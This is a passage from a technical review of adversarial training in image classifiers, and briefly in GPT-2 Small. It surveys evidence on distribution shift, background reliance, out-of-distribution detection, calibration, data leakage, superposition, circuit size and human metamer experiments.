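The robust networks are much larger than the standard one, with 70 layers instead of 28. Size alone might explain the 2.9-point lead of the l-infinity network trained without extra data, since l-infinity training at this radius slightly reduced accuracy in Kireev's paired experiment. The l2 network's 11.4-point lead is harder to explain by size, because that network has the same architecture as the l-infinity one.

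*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial perturbations, often brought little or no robustness to distribution shifts that arise naturally. Most techniques did not help with natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues name large training datasets as the main exception. Only some of the models were adversarially trained, so this finding is about robustness methods in general.

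*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends the comparison beyond classification, covering 76 models that label every pixel of an image and 61 that locate objects. Among the pixel-labelling models, resistance to l2 attacks correlated with accuracy on corrupted images, but not strongly. The usual l-infinity attack of 8/255 defeated almost all of them, which left too little variation to compare. These are mainly ordinary models from a public software library, so the correlation doesn't show how adversarial training affects resistance to attacks or accuracy on corrupted images.

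### Backgrounds that stop predicting the label

Moayeri and colleagues used released models to test their theoretical prediction that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They chose twenty ImageNet networks from Salman's team, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five l2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The networks were otherwise trained the same way, which removes many of the usual differences between released models.

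Clean accuracy on ImageNet still varied a great deal. The standard ResNet-50 scored 75.8%, compared with 56.1% at the largest l2 radius and 54.5% at the largest l-infinity radius. To correct for this, the team divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. For example, if a standard network scores 76% on ImageNet and 38% on shifted images, its ratio is 0.5. A robust network that scores 60% on ImageNet would need to score 30% on the shifted images to match that ratio, and anything lower counts as an additional loss.

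The ratio was roughly the same for robust and standard networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for robust networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds. Blur damages both a cow and the grass behind it, but a network can still use the grass to help identify the cow. ObjectNet breaks such associations between objects and backgrounds, so a network that relies on them loses more accuracy.

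The ratio is an imperfect correction because accuracy on the two test sets may not fall in proportion. If every network lost the same 38 points on ObjectNet, the robust network in the example would score 22%, and its ratio would drop to 0.37 without any change in how it used backgrounds. Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy would be a useful check. The standard ResNet-18 (69.8%) and the ResNet-50 trained with an l-infinity radius of 2/255 (69.1%) are one such pair, although they differ in size. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which could cause some of the drop in accuracy.

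Four other benchmarks test backgrounds more directly.

| Benchmark | Measurement | l2 networks | L-infinity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when random backgrounds replace backgrounds from the object's own class | 9 of 10 lost more than the standard network | 5 of 10 lost more |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | 10 of 10 lost more | 6 of 10 lost more |
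| RIVAL10 (10 classes) | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Fell as the radius grew | Fell |
| Salient ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Sensitivity to noise on the features that define the class, relative to noise elsewhere | Fell as the radius grew | Did not fall consistently |

There is strong evidence that l2 adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to changes in background. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 radius lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Moayeri and colleagues found the same general pattern in wider ResNets and in five other architectures. With l-infinity training, only five or six out of ten networks showed the pattern, which is about what we would expect by chance if the training had no effect.

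The Waterbirds result has another possible explanation. Before testing, the team refitted each network's last layer on images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Salman and colleagues found that frozen features from a network trained with a large l2 radius were worse than standard ones for telling bird species apart. The refitted layer may therefore have relied on the background because the bird features were poor, even if the background features were no stronger than a standard network's.

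Moayeri and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding a spurious feature and measuring resistance to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the colour correlated with the class, then trained ResNet-18s with standard training. When the test images had the same correlation, strengthening it raised accuracy, by up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. A small perturbation cannot easily undo a colour shift across the whole image, so relying on the shift makes a network more robust. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the feature is artificial.

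### Resistance to attacks on shifted images

Robust networks may also lose some of their resistance to attacks when the images change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models on 23 shifts in the images and six kinds of attack that the models had not trained against. They concluded that resistance to attacks generalises poorly to such shifts and described the problem as severe.

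Croce and colleagues described their models as staying robust under distribution shift. They based this largely on a strong correlation between resistance on CIFAR-10 and resistance on its shifted versions, and Li and colleagues also found such correlations. But a correlation mainly shows that the models that are more resistant on CIFAR-10 are also more resistant on the shifted versions, which could be true even if every model lost a quarter of its resistance.

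A model's resistance on ordinary test images predicts its resistance on shifted ones, because the two are related roughly linearly. Li and colleagues used this to argue that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift. They also found that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation helped. The best training schemes greatly improved resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attack while preserving resistance to the usual kind.

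### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and flags the image as unfamiliar if the score is too low. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its top answer. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

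Croce and colleagues used the confidence score to test whether CIFAR-10 networks could flag images of textures, house numbers and the objects in CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar. L-infinity training made detection worse, while l2 networks did about as well as standard ones. One robust network did better than the standard one, but Augustin and colleagues had trained it specifically for detection. Extra data helped standard networks detect unfamiliar images but did not help l-infinity networks similarly.

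Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran a much larger test with 21 detectors, eight sets of unfamiliar images and 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Their adversarially trained networks also came from Salman's team, which had trained one with a radius of zero as a control. The next table gives percentages for that control and seven of the robust networks, with AUROC averaged over detectors and test sets.

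| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| l2, 0.25 | 74.2 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| l2, 1 | 70.5 | 3.4 | 86.0 |
| l2, 3 | 62.9 | 9.1 | 79.9 |
| l2, 5 | 56.2 | 12.7 | 74.5 |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 73.8 | 1.2 | 87.3 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1 | 4.8 | 83.4 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.6 | 13.3 | 70.6 |

Detection got only slightly worse at small radii but much worse at the largest ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors wrongly accepted an average of 42% of unfamiliar images on the control network and 71% on the network trained with an l2 radius of 5.

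Across all 56 networks, detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.2%), then declined slightly. Most of the networks below that level were adversarially trained. The decline above it comes from networks trained with other methods, such as blending pairs of images, so it is not evidence about adversarial training.

Clean accuracy and detection fall together as the radius grows, but misclassification explains only part of the pattern. A detector that relies on confidence could confuse misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so Krumpl and colleagues measured detection separately for familiar images that each network classified correctly and those it got wrong. The average AUROC was about ten points lower for the misclassified images, but both groups showed the same rise and fall.

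As networks' accuracy fell, detection worsened sharply for scores based on confidence, and less for scores based on distances between a network's internal features. Averaged over all the networks, the simple confidence score had an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of 89.7% for both. Croce and colleagues used only the confidence score, so their results may exaggerate how much l-infinity training harms detection in general.

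The two studies seem to disagree about l2 training. Detection may have held up better on CIFAR-10 because the l2 networks there had lost less clean accuracy. They had lost at most seven points, and some had lost none, while the ImageNet network had lost 13. A difference in attack strength does not explain the disagreement. Spread evenly over the image, the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, slightly more than the ImageNet radius of 3 does.

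### Calibration on ordinary images

Croce and colleagues found that l-infinity robust networks had an average calibration error of 21% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4% for the standard network. Nearly all the robust networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One had a calibration error of 70%, and so large a difference between robust networks suggests that the details of each training method also affect calibration.

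Temperature rescaling removed much, but not all, of the calibration gap between robust and standard networks. Most l2 networks were also less well calibrated than the standard one, but one had a calibration error of 1.4% before rescaling, compared with the standard network's 3.7%.

In the table from Krumpl and colleagues, calibration error seems to depend largely on the radius. It was lower than the control's at small radii and nearly four times as high at the largest ones. But Kireev and colleagues found that calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images kept improving as the radius grew. These results are compatible if adversarial training mainly lowers confidence. Standard networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images, so a large reduction would help there. On ordinary images they are only slightly overconfident, so the same reduction would make them underconfident.

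### Unequal accuracy across classes

Average accuracy can hide classes on which a network does badly. Benz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training can produce large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues confirmed that resistance to attack varied widely by class in their l-infinity networks. It was especially poor for deer, a problem they did not see in l2 networks.

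They measured inequality as the standard deviation of accuracy under attack across classes, divided by the average. This figure was lower for networks with higher average resistance, which they interpret as a reduction in disparity. Part of the fall could come from dividing by a higher average. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the average rises from 50% to 65%, the measure drops from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the spread between classes is unchanged. Some training methods also produced more inequality than others with similar average resistance.

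These comparisons are between robust networks. A standard network has almost no accuracy under attack in any class, so the measure cannot show whether adversarial training made accuracy less equal across classes. Testing this would require comparing standard and robust networks' accuracy on ordinary images, class by class. The classes are also animals and vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about fairness between groups of people.

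### Leakage of training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. This can matter for privacy when, for example, the training set consists of data from patients with one disease. The attack works because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they trained on.

Suppose a network classifies all its training images correctly and 85% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "training image" whenever the network is right will identify every training image and 15% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 57.5% when the two kinds are equally common. Perturbing the images first can make the attack more accurate. If the network still correctly classifies 90% of the perturbed training images but only 50% of the perturbed new ones, the same strategy is right 70% of the time.

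Song, Shokri and Mittal had reported in 2019 that adversarial training makes this leakage worse. Croce and colleagues, however, found that leakage varied widely between robust networks. Some leaked less than the standard network, and more robust networks did not reliably leak more. The gap between accuracy on training and test images predicted leakage much better than robustness did, and an attacker who also used the network's confidence learned little more. Methods that reduce overfitting, such as stopping training early, should therefore reduce leakage in robust networks as well.

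## Studies of what robust networks represent

Accuracy, calibration and leakage describe a network's outputs, but researchers have also studied the internal representations of robust networks to find out whether these networks are easier for people to understand. Early studies relied on images computed from the network. Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure how many features a network stores and how much those features overlap.

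### Gradients that resemble the object

The input gradient measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Displayed as an image, it highlights the pixels that affect the prediction most. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks picked out visible parts of the object. Unlike those for standard networks, large perturbations computed on a robust network made an image resemble another class, with smooth intermediate stages like those GANs produce.

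A simple model by Tsipras and colleagues shows how adversarial training can change the features a classifier uses. The label is +1 or −1. One feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 other features, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. But an l-infinity adversary with a radius of 0.08 can change that mean to −0.04 times the label, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. The same adversary can hardly affect the first feature, because its values are so far apart.

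Adversarial training in this model gives a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A classifier that is more accurate than this without the attack must be less accurate under it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with at least 99% accuracy without the attack has at most 19% accuracy under it.

The model may also explain why the gradients look so different. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore has a gradient spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, which would look like grey static, while the gradient of one that uses only the strong feature is a single bright point.

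*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the same contrast across newer architectures. The gradients of robust networks were much smaller and followed the edges in the image. Some of the networks were trained without any attack, using only a penalty on the size of their gradients at ordinary images. Their gradients also looked like images, and their robustness came close to the best known on ImageNet. The clearer gradient images therefore seem to come from low sensitivity, whether or not training involves an adversary.

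### Inverting and visualising features

A gradient describes a network's response to tiny changes in one image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the last hidden layer, whose activations R(x) the final layer uses to choose a class. Like Ilyas and colleagues, who built a dataset this way, they changed a source image x₁ until the network represented it almost identically to a target image x₂:

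$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With a ResNet-50 trained against l2 perturbations, the altered image came to look like the target, regardless of the source.

This result does not seem to follow directly from robustness, which should only keep a network's activations from changing much when the image changes little. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source image could move, the robust network's activations stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the training radius. Inversion also worked on objects from classes the network had never seen and on structured random patterns.

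The recovered images resemble their targets but do not match them exactly. A ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of a standard colour image to 2,048 activations, which means many images must share each representation.

Researchers had inverted standard networks before, but they usually added a penalty for unnatural-looking images. This makes the results hard to interpret, because the realism may come from the penalty instead of the network. Engstrom and colleagues needed no penalty. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) trains a second network, a generator, to turn robust features into more realistic images. The generator learns what images look like from its own training, so its pictures are weaker evidence about the classifier.

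Engstrom and colleagues studied what a single activation responds to by starting from a photograph or random noise and changing the pixels to make that activation as large as possible. Standard networks gave abstract patterns or images that barely differed from the starting point. Robust networks gave recognisable objects and textures, and each activation produced the same concept from every starting point. The concept also appeared in the unaltered test images that raised the activation most, which helps confirm the result because those images don't depend on the visualisation method.

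### Generating and editing images with one classifier

The same technique can edit images. Raising one activation adds the corresponding feature to a photograph, and raising the score of a whole class turns the photograph into an image of that class. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single robust classifier could generate images this way, fill in missing regions, and sharpen low-resolution pictures.

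A PGD attack can synthesize images with a robust network by changing the pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, usually with a much larger radius than in training. To generate a new image, the attack starts from a random one drawn from a simple statistical model of the class. On a standard network, the same attack produces an ordinary adversarial example, with a high score and no visible change. Imperceptible changes do little to raise a robust network's score, so the attack has to add things people can see.

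Most of this evidence is pictures that readers judge by eye, and more formal experiments with observers came later. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still said that the human-likeness of robust networks' representations needed confirmation, although much research already relied on it.

### Whether clearer gradients are truer explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model uses, whether or not it looks sensible. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, the gradients of the standard and adversarially trained classifiers are both faithful, because the weights of a linear classifier describe it completely. The standard classifier's gradient looks like noise because that classifier uses 10,000 weak features. Adversarial training usefully replaces it with a classifier that is easier to explain, but doesn't improve explanations of the original.

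How gradients look is an even less reliable guide to what deep networks represent. The gradients of robust networks tend to follow edges, and any map of an image's edges will resemble the object in it, even one made by an edge detector unconnected to the classifier.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju measured perceptual alignment instead of judging it by eye. They estimated the score of the image distribution, which is the direction of change that makes an image more typical of the data. They compared this direction with each network's gradient using LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased gradually with robustness under all three training objectives. On small ImageNet images, it fell again in excessively robust networks, along with accuracy.

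They attribute good gradients to a network that resists changes leading away from realistic images but still responds to changes that turn one realistic image into another. Too much robustness suppresses its response to both kinds of change. Users who want clear gradients would then need a moderate radius, as would those who want accuracy on corrupted images.

A gradient can agree with the data without being faithful to the model. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* comes closer to testing faithfulness by adding noise to a distractor, a part of the input that does not help with the task. The noise had relatively little effect on robust models. However, Moayeri and colleagues found that as the l2 radius grew, networks became more sensitive to noise on the background relative to noise on the object. Both results can hold because the background, unlike a distractor, often predicts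 the label. A gradient that resembles the object is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the background.

A more direct test would be to remove the pixels that a gradient identifies as important and check whether the prediction changes more than when other pixels are removed. It is hard to compare robust and standard networks this way, because robust networks are trained to respond less to many pixel changes.

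### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

More recent studies try to explain these effects by how networks store features. They assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely appear together.

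The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, then reading feature j from the layer's activations h gives:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The interference in the reading of feature j is the sum of the other features' strengths, each multiplied by its overlap with j. Suppose j overlaps with 100 other features by 0.05 each. A photograph that contains two of them at strength 1 shifts the reading by 0.1. An adversary that activates all 100 at strength 0.1 shifts it by 0.5, even though the l2 norm of the strengths is 1 rather than 1.4. Natural images almost never activate features in such combinations, so ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to reduce the resulting interference.

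In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on one layer's activations. It has many more units than the layer has activations, and each unit has its own direction. The autoencoder must reconstruct the activations x from as few active units as possible:

$$\min\;\Big\|x-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

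Here dᵢ is the direction of unit i, zᵢ is its strength, and λ sets the penalty for using many units at once. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. The units often correspond to concepts that people can name, but the number of units is partly a choice. When the penalty is weak, a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several finer ones.

### Evidence that robust networks have less superposition

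Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is a cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. Their first experiments used toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. In such models, the average number of features per unit can be read directly from the weights. When Gorton and Lewis made features rarer in the data, the models stored more of them and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where they stored features in exactly opposite pairs.

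They then trained the models on equal parts clean and adversarial data, with an l2 radius of 10% of the input's length. This reduced superposition at a given rarity. In one pair they examined closely, the standard model had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet ResNet-18s that Salman's team had trained with l2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained TopK autoencoders, which kept 8, 16 or 32 units active, on the outputs of the four main stages. With the same number of active units, reconstruction error was consistently lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct.

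The reconstruction error is only a proxy for how much a layer's features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing except reduced overlap that would lower it, but Terzi and colleagues had already found that robust classifiers use less information about each image. If a layer contains less information, the same number of units can reconstruct it better even if its features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in complexity. They also appear to misstate the widths of the ResNet-18's four stages as 256 to 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a ResNet-18 has a width of 512.

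They also counted how many autoencoder units an image activates. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 units on average, one-step adversarial examples 128, and PGD examples 351. The PGD result fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, although a comparison with random noise of the same size would be useful.

### How attacks use interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked with features whose directions they already knew. A classifier's final layer has one weight vector per class, and if there are more classes than dimensions, some of those vectors must overlap. In a linear network with a first layer W, the l2 attack that best turns class j into class k is proportional to:

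$$W^{T}(w_k-w_j)$$

where wⱼ and wₖ are the two class vectors. PGD knows nothing about this formula, but the attacks it found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Random directions had a similarity of zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. Here Stevinson and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it changed the correct answer too.

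Interference may also explain why attacks transfer between models. Strong correlations in the training data made separately trained models arrange their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks on one model also fooled another. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The effect was less consistent in vision transformers trained on photographs. In a network that compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between class vectors predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, so these overlaps explain much less about attacks on a network with as many dimensions as classes. Compression to two dimensions also cut clean accuracy from 89% to 59%, although Stevinson and colleagues found the same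 trend in overlap in ResNet-50s that lost less accuracy.

The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. It leaves the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work, so its results support the proposed mechanism but don't show that robust networks have less superposition.

### When robust networks gain features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They first compute each autoencoder unit's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs, and then the number of effective features F:

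$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Superposition is F, the number of effective features, divided by the number of neurons in the layer. If four units have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one unit has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. In toy models where Bereska and colleagues could also measure superposition directly from the weights, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.94.

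They then trained image classifiers of many sizes against PGD attacks of increasing strength.

| Setting | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two-class tasks | Up to twice as many |
| Ten-class tasks | Up to 60% fewer |
| Smallest one-layer networks | Fewer |
| Largest one-layer networks | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
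| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the difficulty of the task with the capacity of the network. In their account, a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one already at capacity has to drop features. Some of the data do not fit this explanation. In three-class tasks, for instance, a weak attack increased the number of features and a stronger one reduced it.

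The account could reconcile these results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who also tested ResNet-18s, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take up more of such a network's capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the two teams used different measures. The number of effective features depends on how evenly a layer spreads its activation over the autoencoder's units, while the reconstruction error depends on how well a few units can describe each input. A robust network could use a wider range of features overall and still need only a few for any one image. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

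### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that robust models have less superposition because they discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. He multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of feature rarity he tested. The standard model kept all 100 at two of these levels.

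The experiment's settings almost guarantee this striking match. The attack radius was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 or more for these data, and none of the 70 weak features exceeds 0.2. The adversary can therefore change a weak feature by several times its maximum value, while ignoring the feature adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which robust models drop more features than standard ones.

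Ilyas and colleagues defined a non-robust feature as one that helps to predict the label until an adversary changes it, but these models reconstruct their input and have no labels. In the toy model, "non-robust" only means small. Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation and that the idea needs testing in real networks.

### Whether less superposition makes a model easier to understand

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for interpretability. Gorton and Lewis argue that without superposition a neuron can represent a single concept, so robustness and interpretability research largely share a goal. Bereska and colleagues point out that robust networks can seem easier to interpret even though some have more features. Adversarial training might replace obscure shortcuts with richer features that people recognise, or it might make networks easier to interpret only when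 they lose features. Neither team measured how well people could understand the networks.

Almost all of this work uses toy models or image classifiers. Bereska and colleagues also measured superposition in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but did not train it adversarially. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides the first controlled test on an adversarially trained language model. It examines whether a model with simpler representations also performs a task through a smaller circuit, meaning a smaller set of connections between its components.

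Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens of text to produce a standard version and a robust version. The standard version was trained normally. For the robust version, half the loss came from text whose word embeddings had been perturbed by a ten-step PGD attack. The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is Anna. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on it.

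The robust model's representations were simpler. Autoencoders of the same size, using an average of 32 units per token, had a 2.7% lower reconstruction error on the robust model than on the standard model. On the name task, 1,196 autoencoder units were active for the robust model, compared with 1,612 for the standard model.

To measure circuits, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections by their estimated importance to the task. He kept the top ones and replaced the signals in the others with signals from sentences in which the two names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that the kept connections restore. The table gives the number of connections at which each model first reached a given level of faithfulness.

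| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs no more connections than the robust one to account roughly for the behaviour, and it needs fewer to account for 70% of it. To account for nearly all of it, the standard model needs about half of its connections, while the robust model needs 6%. Simpler representations therefore did not mean a smaller circuit at every level. Elimadi counts only circuits that account for at least 85% of the behaviour, and in that range the robust model's circuit was never larger.

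The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the three other robust models that passed his checks, and in a pair of models trained on a different collection of text. He tested only certain circuit sizes, most about double the previous one, so small differences would not show up. The gap at 95% is too large to be explained by this coarse spacing.

The two versions performed equally well only on the name task. On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard one 0.67, so a smaller circuit there could reflect weaker ability. GPT-2 Small is also very small by current standards, and larger models may have enough spare capacity to gain features under adversarial training, as some of the image networks did. Even at 2,000 connections, someone would have to work out what the robust model's circuit does, and Elimadi did not test whether people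 find that easier.

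## Experiments with human observers and neural recordings

The images that researchers computed from robust networks were recognisable, which suggested that adversarial training makes a network's invariances more like those of human vision. An invariance is a kind of change to the input that leaves the response the same, such as a change in lighting that doesn't stop people from recognising a cup.

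Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the small changes in adversarial examples, which people ignore, but it does not directly stop the network from ignoring changes that people notice. A network that measured only the average colour of an image would barely react to small perturbations, but it could not tell a cat from a cushion of the same colour. Experiments with people are therefore needed to test whether robust networks share human invariances.

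### How the metamer test works

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for invariances that networks have and people lack. They used model metamers, artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network.

1. Run a natural image through the network and record its activations A at one stage.
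2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, keeping the network's weights fixed. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's far better than those of random pairs of images do, and if the network puts both images in the same class.
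5. Ask people what the result shows.

Engstrom and colleagues had inverted robust networks in much the same way, but they judged the images by eye. Feather and colleagues matched activations at many different stages of the networks and measured how often people recognised the resulting images.

Every later stage of the network responds to the metamer almost exactly as it does to the original. If people share the network's invariances, they should see the same object in both. Passing this test does not show that a network is human-like, because a network that copied its input would also pass.

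### Recognition of images and speech

In the vision experiments, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The team began with 400 photographs and analysed data from 270 people across 12 experiments. In the hearing experiments, 120 people listened to two-second speech clips and picked the middle word from a list of 793.

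For ten networks with standard training, human recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, even though the networks still classified them as they did the originals. Late-stage speech metamers from two hearing networks also sounded like noise.

The team then tried several ways to make the visual metamers more recognisable.

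| Change | Effect on people's recognition |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still near chance at the final stages |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training with random perturbations | No benefit comparable to adversarial training |
| Standard network, with a preference for smooth images in step 3 | Improved, but less than with adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Improved in all five networks |

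Metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural images. With only 16 options, people can score above chance even on badly distorted images, so the scores make the remaining gap look smaller than it is.

The random perturbations were the same size as the adversarial ones, so direction clearly matters at that size. Kireev and colleagues found that much larger noise worked best for corrupted images, and this comparison does not rule out that larger noise would help here too.

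Adversarial training also helped with speech, but the benefit depended on which representation of the sound was perturbed. Perturbing the sound wave improved recognition in four of five networks. Perturbing the cochleagram, which represents the sound as the changing strength of different frequencies, improved it more, and in every network tested. Late-stage speech metamers were still harder to recognize than natural speech.

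### Whether robustness causes the improvement

Across all the vision networks, those that resisted attacks better had more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, although a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognisable.

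Two modified versions of AlexNet support this conclusion. One had filters that reduced aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network shrinks an image without first removing its finest detail. The other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. They were equally robust to attacks, but the anti-aliasing version's metamers were much more recognisable at intermediate stages and slightly more recognisable at the final ones.

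Feather and colleagues suggest that standard networks have invariances that neither people nor other networks share. Other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across networks and stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of these unshared invariances.

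### Recognisable metamers without adversarial training

If the peculiarities differ from network to network, matching several networks at once should cancel many of them out. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with four standard convolutional networks. Their method repeatedly cycles through the networks, adjusting the image to match each one for ten steps before switching to the next.

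The resulting images remained recognisable even when Lukas and colleagues matched activations 80% of the way through each network, a depth at which metamers from single networks had usually become unrecognisable. They measured recognition with image-quality metrics and the accuracy of about 25 other networks, not with an experiment on people. By these measures, adversarial training is not necessary for producing recognisable late-stage metamers.

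In their own results, an ensemble of adversarially trained vision transformers produced clear, natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified, which is a reason to doubt that networks can stand in for people here. Combining networks also does not always work, since an ensemble of standard transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable.

Using an ensemble also leaves each network unchanged. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, and one network records their sum while another records their difference. Many other images have the same sum or the same difference, but only the original has both. An image matched to both networks can therefore look right even if neither network has human-like invariances. Adversarial training instead changes the invariances of a single network, which is what matters if that network is to serve as a model of human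 vision.

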